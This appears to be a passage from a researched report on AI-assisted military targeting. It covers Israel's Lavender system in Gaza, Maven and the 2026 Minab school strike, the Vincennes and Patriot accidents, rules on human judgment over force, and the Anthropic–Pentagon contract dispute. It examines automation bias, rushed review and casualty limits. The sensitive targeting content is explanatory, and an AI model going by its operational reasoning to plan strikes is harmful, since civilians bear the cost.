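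Lavender proposes people as targets, scoring each person on how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phone numbers could raise the score. Abraham (2024) revealed the system in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. *‘Lavender’* reports that the system had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

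The third tool, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on Lavender's list to their homes. Democracy Now!, in an interview with Abraham, says it was designed to help the military attack them at night, when they were with their families. An intelligence officer quoted in IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* said the army bombed homes "as a first option" because they were easier to hit.

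According to Ynetnews, Israeli intelligence checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions, found that 90% were right and then approved its wide use. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants. How bad the errors were depends on what the checkers counted as membership, and that definition is not public. It is also unclear how many people on the list Israel attacked.

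Human review should have caught some of these errors. One officer told Abraham, in an excerpt published by Longreads (2024), that staff normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. This check would catch an error only if the person selected was a woman. The Post's sources said that reviews took from three minutes to five hours. They also said that the military had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, cut this to one when the war began, and sometimes attacked with none.

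Commanders also accepted far more civilian deaths than before. A former legal adviser to the military told the Post that the accepted ratio in 2014 was one civilian for a senior militant. The Israeli group Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimony, put it at about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member in the new war, and The New York Times reported 20. +972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'* reports that the military knowingly approved a strike on one top commander that would kill hundreds of civilians.

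The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny much of this. They told The Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that they use no AI system that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. They said analysts must check every target independently, and commanders must weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage for each target, not by category. The IDF also rejected any claim that they had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

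Some of these accounts are compatible. A directive may require an independent check that hurried staff skip. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF do not seem to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. But the IDF's statement about prediction contradicts the three people who told the Post that Lavender estimates how likely someone is to be a militant. Two investigations with many inside sources carry considerable weight, although most of those sources are anonymous. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully verify the claims unless the IDF open their systems to inspection.

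In a footnote to their study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues say they think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. The Post investigation they cite supports them on typical review times. But it also describes soldiers who attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all, so the early reports were probably right about some strikes.

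### Who chose the pattern of harm

Gaza is the closest known case to a plan that meets its stated limit and still does enormous harm. If the reporting is accurate, a strike that killed a junior militant and 15 of his relatives and neighbours could be within the limit. But the harm doesn't seem to have come from a loophole that the software's users had missed.

+972 Magazine's sources said the users knew roughly how many civilians an attack would probably kill, because the files on most potential targets, including homes, included an estimate. "We know exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home," one of them said. People also raised the limit on civilian deaths and built a tool to find men at home. They chose many targets for reasons that had little to do with AI. By the military's figures, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were "power targets", such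 as high-rises and public buildings. Sources said the main purpose of attacking these was to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas.

The limit still influenced which plans looked best. One source said that a senior officer had set the goal of killing as many Hamas operatives as possible. Under the 2014 ratio, bombing a junior member's family home would have failed the check, so staff would have had to target him somewhere else. A limit of 15 or 20 made it permissible to bomb the home, which was the easiest place to find him. Any person or machine planning strikes to kill as many militants as possible within that limit would have favoured homes.

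A limit on each strike also doesn't cap the total harm from a long list of targets, some of whom will be misidentified. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes on people identified as junior militants, each at the limit of 15 expected civilian deaths. If 10% of the identifications are wrong, 100 strikes kill the wrong person, and 1,500 of the 15,000 expected bystander deaths bring no military gain. These figures show only what the rule would permit, since real strikes would often kill fewer people.

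Lavender supplied the names. The Post reports that some people familiar with the system blame automation for the higher limits, because it made generating large numbers of low-ranking targets easy. Commanders chose the pattern, and the software let them repeat it thousands of times. The raised limit would have mattered much less if analysts had still been producing 50 targets a year.

Counting targets can mislead commanders too. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official, who thinks leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The number of targets struck is a proxy for winning. Nine months after the first thousand strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. Former officials said the software had largely done what its programmers intended.

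### The claim that AI spares civilians

Supporters of these systems argue that most wrongful strikes start with bad information, so better information should save lives. The Joint Chiefs attribute most collateral damage incidents to misidentified targets, which supports the first claim. Manson says in an interview republished by TechYes that many of the US operators who worked on Maven meant to reduce civilian harm.

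AI could plausibly help reduce civilian harm. The IDF count the civilians near a target by combining image recognition on drone footage with mobile phone signals. A count made shortly before a strike should be more accurate than a table of average population, though it may miss small children and anyone whose phone is off. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes systems that look for passing civilians and for the symbols on humanitarian sites, and pause an attack when they find them. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America made an argument for speed, telling the Post that the faster Israel destroys enemy capabilities, the shorter a war will be and the fewer people will die.

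Supporters offer very little data for these claims. The IDF told the Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage" but gave no figures for comparison. Palantir, when asked about Somalia for Shabibi's investigation, called its technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", also without figures. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, but its evidence concerns productivity. The Belfer Center gives no results from the field. As for shorter wars, the fighting in Gaza had lasted 14 months by the time of the Post's investigation, and nobody has shown whether it would have lasted longer without AI. Gaza's health ministry had by then counted 45,000 dead. The ministry does not separate civilians from fighters, and Israel disputes its figures.

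If the limit on civilian deaths per strike and the number of strikes stay the same, better information probably saves civilians. But an accurate count of 14 civilians in a building protects none of them if the limit is 15, and an army that saves time on each strike may use it to carry out more strikes. In Gaza, both the limits and the number of targets rose, which could easily outweigh any gain in accuracy.

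### How much time each target gets

People often infer from the pace of these campaigns that nobody can have reviewed the targets properly. The average time available is

minutes per target = (reviewers on duty × minutes in the period) ÷ targets

The number of targets is public for several campaigns, but the number of reviewers mostly isn't, so the table relies on the assumptions given in its third column.

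| Case | Reported | Assumed | Time per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, first day | 1,000 targets in 24 hours | One 20-person cell in two shifts, so 10 on duty | 14 minutes |
| Iran, first 38 days | 13,000 targets, or 342 a day | The same | 42 minutes |
| Gaza, first five days | 2,687 targets; about 300 staff at the targeting centre | A third of the staff review targets in two shifts, so 50 on duty | 134 minutes |
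| US Army goal | 1,000 decisions in an hour | 20 reviewers, all on duty | 72 seconds |

The Iran figures are probably too low, because the campaign surely had more than one cell. With 100 reviewers on duty, there would be 144 minutes per target on the first day. But two people should check each target, which halves the time. Reviewers also have to read the proposals they reject, and if they reject two for every one they approve, the time falls to a third.

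Strikes can also come much faster than the average rate for a longer period. The historian Adam Raz, who interviewed Israeli soldiers, calculated that the IDF hit about two targets a minute at the height of the bombing, while the official count for the first five days works out at one every 2.7 minutes. Even at Raz's rate, if 50 reviewers had been on duty, each could have spent 25 minutes on a target.

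On these assumptions, the tempo in Gaza did not require anyone to approve a target in 20 seconds. An officer who described reviews of that length said he did "dozens of them every day". Sixty such reviews take 20 minutes. He may have had a lot of other work, or the targeted men may have stayed at home too briefly for a longer check. But he also said, "I had zero added-value as a human," which suggests his superiors did not expect him to find mistakes. In that case, more time would have made little difference unless they also gave him a reason to reject a target.

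The Army's goal differs because its pace alone, at 72 seconds per decision, would rule out careful review. Probasco writes that Army leaders hoped to reach a thousand decisions an hour. Airwars reports that Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the agency that runs Maven, later described the system as already capable of this. In both accounts, a "decision" can mean either choosing or dismissing a target. Many dismissals should be quick, but learning what a water pump does for the village downstream would take longer.

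### Records that would allow a comparison

A proper study would compare strikes with and without AI in the same war and months, under the same rules. For each strike, researchers would need to know whether software had proposed or ranked the target, which casualty limit applied, how many civilian deaths the staff expected, how long each reviewer spent and how many people died. They would also need the proposals that reviewers rejected, because a review that rejects nothing is probably a formality.

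The study would need about 900 strikes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 15% in the share of strikes that harm civilians. The Somalia comparison had 64 strikes in one group and 153 in the other. The war with Iran provides more than enough strikes, but the United States has not published the records.

The Pentagon keeps secret how many strikes used Maven. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the Pentagon's investigations of civilian harm, and none examined the technology used to choose the target. Israel's internal records may also be incomplete. Former officials told the Post that intelligence reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm.

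Records of deaths are also getting harder to obtain. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025. Congress still requires an annual report from the Pentagon, which accepts in the latest one that two strikes in Yemen killed more than 140 civilians (Airwars, *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026). But Zahn (2026) finds in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* that the military has not accounted for dozens of other victims from the same year.

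Recording the use of AI should be relatively easy. Whitworth's agency already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products, and the military could copy that notice into the file for each strike.

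## The Minab school strike and two earlier accidents

Accident investigations can reveal more than counts of civilian deaths about what the people who approved a strike knew at the time. On the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab, and journalists, a UN mission and the Pentagon have since tried to establish how the school became a target. Two earlier, better-documented accidents help to interpret the strike. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes misread correct information on their screens and shot down an airliner. In 2003 Patriot air-defence crews believed wrong information and shot down friendly aircraft.

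### The strike of 28 February 2026

The strike happened on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. According to a reconstruction by the news agency AP, bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and staff at the Shajarah Tayyebeh school decided to send the children home and telephoned their parents. Many parents had not arrived when the first missile hit at about 11:16. Airwars (2026) quotes a surviving teacher who said the second missile followed less than a minute later, and a Red Crescent doctor who said it hit the area around the prayer room, where staff had moved pupils for safety. Most accounts describe two Tomahawk cruise missiles, though Iran's education ministry spoke of three strikes.

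Reported death tolls range from 156 to at least 175. The highest comes from early coverage such as Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*. Iranian state media gave 168. In April, the Minab prosecutor lowered the count to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from the clinic next door and a teacher's unborn child. Airwars has since identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and its upper estimate is 168. The true number is probably near 157, because the prosecutor's count is close to that figure and Airwars looked for independent sources for each name.

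### How a school stayed on a target list

The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Over a decade ago, the authorities fenced it off from the base and turned it into a school. Bloomberg's investigation of the strike dated the finished walls and separate entrances to 2017, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). A satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Some of the pupils were children of Guard officers, but this did not affect their legal protection.

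Central Command took its coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency database that still showed the school as part of the base, according to a preliminary finding described in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). One analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main database. A US official told AP that the people who prepared targets did not know the building was a school.

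Senator Tim Kaine complained in a July letter to Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" after the analyst's warning, and asked for an explanation by mid-August (Kaine, 2026). If he is right, the staff who revalidated it were probably rereading the same record, so the extra checks could not catch the error.

The same entry would have made most of the written limits on the strike ineffective. The no-strike list protects a school only if someone has added it. A casualty estimate depends on who the planners think is in the building, so they would presumably have counted few or no civilians in a structure listed as part of a naval base. An estimate that low would not have reached any threshold for referring the decision to a higher commander. All these rules were written with places like schools in mind, but they failed because the planners applied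 them to false information.

Cuts to civilian-harm staff made it less likely that anyone would find the error. Under Hegseth, the Pentagon cut these staff by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. Wes Bryant, who had worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that the cuts stopped the centre's work on updating no-strike lists. But he also said that people there already knew the list was out of date. No one had acted on the analyst's note for more than five years before the cuts began, so even a full team might have failed to connect it to the target.

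### The review before the strike

Because the base was a fixed site, planners would have treated it as a deliberate target, selected well in advance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Central Command keeps a list of targets that the US has compiled over decades, and military lawyers examine it. Reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can use computer-vision software to look for changes between old and new satellite images.

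It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison at Minab. The software best able to detect a new wall is used only after a person becomes suspicious, but a reviewer who saw a current photograph without an older one beside it had little reason to think the wall was new.

Reviewers also had less time than in earlier wars. The order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February, and Maven cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes.

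According to CNN's sources, senior commanders approved strikes despite database warnings that the information on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of the sources told Cohen (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*) that the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school.

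This may be the most troubling detail in the public record, since a building cannot move and waiting a day to check it would probably have done little harm. It is harder to judge how clear the warning was. If hundreds of targets carried one, it would not have singled out the school, and checking them all would have meant a smaller or later first wave, though that was still an option. The number of targets with such warnings is not public, nor is the name of whoever gave the final approval.

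### Conflicting accounts of AI's part

People with knowledge of the strike have described AI's role in different ways, and the emphasis has shifted over time. The table includes the findings of the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, which Anzalone (2026) quotes in *UN Report*, and a remark by retired general David Petraeus, which EconoTimes reported in *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

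| Date in 2026 | Who gave the account | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| 18 March | Former officials and people familiar with the campaign, to Albergotti | People made the mistake, and AI would probably have avoided it |
| July | Officials and other sources, to AP and CNN | The data was old, the analyst's finding did not spread and commanders bypassed warnings; they did not blame AI |
| September | The UN mission | The US failed to verify the target, most likely because of outdated intelligence |
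| September | Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, to Bloomberg | Overreliance on AI contributed, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts |
| September | Palantir, to Bloomberg | The company is not responsible for the underlying data, and there is no evidence that its software was at fault |
| 23 October | Petraeus | AI helped with targeting, but a human probably made the final decision |

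Albergotti's sources spoke less than three weeks after the strike, and some were former officials explaining how targeting normally works. Bloomberg's sources had been involved in the investigation, so their account of what went wrong deserves more weight. But Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, goes too far, because he lists AI as one of three failures in his own summary.

Most of these accounts are compatible. People created the false entry and failed to correct it, and others relied on software to catch the error. According to Bloomberg, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. EconoTimes adds that Bloomberg reported Maven had recommended the site. The site had been on American lists for years, so any recommendation probably meant retrieving and ranking an old entry rather than discovering a new target.

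It is harder to explain why staff waited in vain for a warning from Maven when the databases carried warnings about old data. Perhaps the warnings did not carry over into Maven, or perhaps the commanders saw them and the staff did not. If the warnings did not carry over, the systems need better connections. But if commanders saw the warnings and went ahead, better software would only have given them another warning to bypass.

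The software apparently gave the staff no information about the age of the data, and they took the lack of a warning as a good sign. Psychologists call this an omission error. Most experiments on automation bias study a different mistake, in which people accept a wrong answer. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are based on false records. If reviewers check for themselves and find half of them, five wrongful strikes go ahead. If the reviewers stop checking because they wrongly think the software does it, all ten go ahead.

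After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it, including errors that human reviewers missed. This is weak evidence against Palantir's denial, because a company can improve a product without having been at fault, but it does suggest that such a check was feasible. If the function found eight of the ten false records, it would do better than the reviewers in the example, and together they might let through only one. That depends on reviewers continuing to look for errors, which they may be less inclined to do now that Maven has the function some of them had assumed it had.

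The UN mission concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, and rejected the idea that they had missed the base next door. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, because it acted with "the requisite mental element of recklessness" in failing to verify the target. The mission did not need to find that anyone knew the building was a school. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible. If the mission's reasoning is right, relying on software to check the data, without confirming that it does, would be a poor defence.

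The Pentagon's report could settle several of these questions. In March, the White House said that the Pentagon would release it in full (Dawn, *US Department of War will release full investigation into Minab school killing*, 2026). An officer from outside Central Command submitted the findings in April. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not come out before the midterm elections on 3 November (DeCamp, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 23 October. The phrase "overreliance on AI" therefore comes only from officials' descriptions of the report, and it could mean anything from skipping a required check to working too fast.

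CNN's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders still attacking Iran could have used it to avoid mistakes. Central Command also never ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a strike of this importance. A US official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace that review. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to explain a 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul and accept responsibility for it.

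### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship shot it down about seven minutes later, killing all 290 people on board. The captain believed he was firing at an F-14 fighter.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, had tracked the aircraft correctly. Navy investigators found from its recordings that the airliner had climbed steadily along a commercial route while transmitting a civilian code. Yet men in the ship's command centre told the captain that it was descending towards them and speeding up. One of them had earlier reported a code associated with Iranian F-14s, which his equipment had probably picked up from a military aircraft on the ground. Another crew member checked the airline timetable but overlooked the flight. The investigators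 thought that once the crew expected an attack, some of them unconsciously distorted what they saw to fit that expectation, which the investigators called "scenario fulfillment".

Aegis supplied numbers from which the crew could have worked out that the aircraft was an airliner, but it did not identify it as one, so trusting the machine would not have been enough. The large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to read its altitude on a small screen at two different times and compare the readings. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after first regarding the aircraft as a possible threat, while a gun battle was going on. An arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing might have helped more than extra data.

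A nearby frigate, USS Sides, also had the aircraft on radar, and the frigate's captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat. According to the Navy's investigation, he considered how little an F-14 could do against ships, so the wrong identification did not lead him to see a threat. Reviewers can guard against a false label in the same way, by asking separately what a target is and how much danger it poses. In the Minab case, the 2019 analyst had also reached a better judgment than the people who approved the strike, but the attack went ahead in both cases.

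### The Patriot shootdowns

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, people made the opposite mistake. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. A Patriot radar later locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar and damaged it. On 2 April, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, was apparently not working. British investigators found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. The crew were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising threats in general, not on spotting false alarms. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the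 software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

Waiting is much easier to recommend in hindsight. If the object had been a real anti-radiation missile, a crew that waited might have died. A person in that position formally has a veto, but the system's design and the training both push them towards firing.

The Pentagon's Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, later noted that Patriot units faced only nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 Patriot units in the area, the system had perhaps millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. Suppose the software recognised all nine missiles and made one mistake per million observations, over three million observations. It would raise nine true alarms and three false ones, so a quarter of its alarms would be wrong. Crews who trusted the system because of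 its high overall accuracy would have overestimated how likely an alarm was to be right. The board recommended more involvement and control by operators, which would help only if they also had the time and information to disagree with the system.

Advice to trust machines more would have helped aboard the Vincennes but made the Patriot accidents more likely, and advice to trust them less would have done the opposite. At Minab, neither would have much helped a reviewer who did not know which facts the software had checked. In all three cases, people needed a quick way to test the specific claim in front of them, such as whether the aircraft was climbing, whether the "missile" was flying like one, or whether the building had changed since someone last identified it.

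### How such reviewers would handle a less visible harm

According to reports, the Minab strike resulted from failures of data and checking. There is no evidence that an optimiser searched many plans and found that hitting a school scored well, or that it exploited a gap in the rules. A cruise missile attack on a naval base is also a very conventional plan. The case therefore does not support the claim that machines produce plans like move 37 in war.

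The Minab strike is still relevant to how people would review such a plan. The facts about the school were unusually easy to find. Satellite images showed the playground, an analyst had noticed the change, and the school even appeared in a scan of Iranian business listings, according to Reuters. Every officer in the chain would have known that a school is protected. In the invented case of the drainage pump, the record is accurate and the target is lawful, so a reviewer would have to discover that a village's wells depend on the pump. That seems unlikely if the review is like the one that missed the school.

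Minab supports only limited conclusions. Investigators study the strike because it went wrong, and the number of false entries reviewers caught that week is not public. The official figures don't help estimate an error rate either. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told senators in May that there was one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions, but an official quoted by The Intercept (2026) said hundreds of cases were waiting for review.

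The other reason is that an unusual plan might get more attention. The strike at Minab looked routine, and routine targets give a busy reviewer no reason to stop. A proposal to bomb a drainage pump might at least make someone ask why. They would be less certain to ask who else uses the pump, since the obvious question about a strange plan is whether it will work. On the first day of the war, with a thousand targets to hit and warnings already set aside, reviewers may have had little patience for either question.

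Anyone who knew the answer would also need a way to pass it on. Among other questions, Kaine asked Hegseth what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target. The analyst in 2019 had something definite to report, that the building was a school and so should come off the list. An engineer who knew about the wells could not say that the database was wrong, because the pump really is railway equipment. Palantir's new function, which checks a target's record for inaccuracies, would presumably find none.

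## Rules and procedures meant to keep human judgment in strike decisions

Governments have written many rules about who must decide to use force, but few about how that person should check a recommendation from software. The most detailed rules apply to autonomous weapons and don't cover systems such as Maven. An officer can follow all the rules and still approve a strike without knowing how old the data is or who else depends on the target.

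### What the main texts require

The best-known standard is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The later version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), people must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but the weapon can then operate by itself, so the standard does not require a human in the loop.

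The directive also requires testers to try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get the operator's input. Relevant staff must be able to audit its data sources. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before they enter service. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles are exempt from this review if they fire only at objects such as incoming missiles.

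Many of these requirements would suit targeting software too, but the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". It also excludes laser-guided bombs because an operator guides them. The directive may therefore cover neither the software nor the bomb in a strike that Maven recommends, though the law of war and the rules of engagement still apply.

Other texts cover more systems but are less specific:

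| Text | Words on the human role | Autonomous weapons | Decision-support systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Yes | No |
| US military AI principles (2020) | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | Yes | Yes |
| UK Joint Service Publication 936 (2024) | "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised" | Yes | Yes |
| NATO AI principles (2021) | "clear human responsibility" | Yes | Yes |
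| UN draft (June 2026) | "assessment of legal obligations by a human" | Yes | No |

The American, British and NATO principles apply to military AI in general, so they cover an officer who approves a target in Maven. But none of the quoted phrases specifies what that officer should check or how long to spend on it. NATO's targeting doctrine is more useful because it applies whichever tool the staff use. It requires staff to test the intelligence behind a proposed target and confirm that the target is lawful. Immediately before the attack, the people carrying it out must confirm that they have found the right object.

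The American wording may have changed since 2023. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which calls for faster adoption of AI and ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision, including shorter testing and less room for human judgment. By law, the Pentagon must tell Congress about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it.

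Congress may also put the standard into law, which would make it harder for a defense secretary to drop. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defense bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The relevant sections cover military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so they might apply to some decision-support systems. Someone would still have to decide what level of judgment is appropriate.

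### The UN negotiating text

Since 2017, a group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The chair's draft of 5 June 2026 describes autonomous weapons as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without their operator intervening. It calls for human judgment and control suited to the situation and the weapon, and for their main functions to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The group's final session began on 31 August, ahead of a review conference in November. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a few countries can block a binding rule.

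Even if every country accepted this draft, it would not cover most of the targeting described so far. It excludes weapons that attack a target a person has already chosen, and a target counts as chosen by a person even when software proposed it. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, expects autonomous weapons to do only the last part of target selection, such as matching an object to a profile, because a weapon carries much less computing power than a headquarters has (*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). Headquarters staff and their software would still do the earlier and larger part, which the draft would not cover.

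Some proposals would close this gap. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon did this, Maven could be subject to requirements like the directive's for realistic testing and auditable data.

The campaign group Article 36 calls for a halt to AI target recommendations until there are international rules (Guyot and Moyes, 2026, *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*). It argues that those rules should stop AI from being the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions, make countries disclose which AI targeting functions they use and any resulting harm, and give people a right to keep their personal data out of such systems.

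Disclosure would help outsiders compare strikes with and without AI. The case for a complete halt depends on accepting that AI has made targeting worse overall. Guyot and Moyes think the pattern so far, more attacks with little human review, outweighs benefits that nobody has demonstrated. Some campaigns have followed that pattern, but a halt could stop armed forces from using software that spots mistakes in human target lists. A ban on AI as the "primary basis" would be easy to evade, since an officer could nearly always name a second source.

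### The duty to verify a target

Additional Protocol I requires people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its target is military. Sari divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information about the target, assessing how reliable that information is, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one covered by that decision. Sari calls the last task "individuation".

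Individuation matters because the duty concerns a particular object. Planners may know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but they must still establish that the vehicle on the screen is a launcher and not, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van.

People can finish all four tasks before launching a weapon if a person has already chosen the target, but not if the weapon is autonomous, because it has not yet found a target when they activate it. Before launching a Harpy drone, for example, people decide that active enemy radars in general are lawful targets, compile a library of their signals and set how close a match must be. After launch, the drone alone identifies the specific radar to attack. It circles an area, compares any signal it detects with the library and dives on the radar if the two match, but breaks off if the radar switches off.

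This has consequences for other duties too. Nobody can judge whether harm to civilians would be excessive without knowing what the target is and who is near it. If the weapon chooses the target after launch, its operator can't make a full proportionality judgment beforehand. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of the argument, Sari describes three ways to deal with this:

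- The weapon can return the decision to a person, which costs time and much of the reason for having such a weapon.
- The weapon can make the judgment itself, which for proportionality is widely agreed to be beyond current systems.
- The weapon can break off whenever it meets a case it can't judge, which is technically easiest but makes it less useful. To comply fully, it would have to do this even when only civilian property was at risk.

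The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), by contrast, treats an attack as beginning when the user activates the weapon, and wants the user to be satisfied at that point that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful. To make that realistic, it proposes strict limits on the kinds of target, on the area and duration of the weapon's operation, and on the situations in which people may use it. It accepts that machines can do technical tasks but wants people to make all legal determinations.

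Sari replies that the two can't be cleanly separated, because matching a signal to a stored profile is part of the verification that the law requires. The ICRC also accepts that attackers must keep checking a target during an attack, and Sari argues that only the machine can do this after activation. If no legal determination could ever be left to a machine, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, and the ICRC does not hold that all such weapons are unlawful.

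Sari is probably right about when the duty ends, but the ICRC's limits still make sense. If a weapon operates for 20 minutes over an empty stretch of sea and attacks only warships, its operator can foresee nearly everything it might hit. The longer it operates over a town, the more the result depends on a judgment that nobody has made. Sari's analysis gives a reason to impose such limits, even though Sari rejects the ICRC's account of who performs the legal assessment.

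With a decision-support system, a person sees the target before anyone launches a weapon, so people have time to complete the whole duty. But the law requires only what is feasible, and officers with hundreds of targets may say they could not feasibly check the information behind the software's summary. The Pentagon's law of war manual lists checking the accuracy and reliability of information first among the feasible precautions, so an officer who reads only a score has skipped that step unless someone else has done it.

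Verification would not protect the village that depends on the drainage pump, because the duty is only to check whether the pump is a military objective, and it is. Harm to the people who drink from the wells falls under proportionality and the other precautions.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI can also limit how armed forces use it, as Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to do in 2026. In July 2025, the Pentagon had given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic has said that national security agencies use its models for intelligence analysis, operational planning and other work.

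The Congressional Research Service cites reports that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic reportedly asked about the military's use of its model, and officials began to worry that it might try to restrict that use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing a court opinion, reports that Hegseth told the Pentagon in January to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts, and on 24 February gave Anthropic three days to accept. The company refused because it wanted to keep its bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

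Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that today's "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The Pentagon argued that it should be able to use Anthropic's model for any lawful purpose, and that it could not depend on a supplier that might interfere. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In early March the Pentagon formally labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered its products removed within 180 days.

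Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had issued its designations under two separate laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that one designation was unlawful and had violated the company's constitutional rights. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not fit a "genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might alter Claude to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

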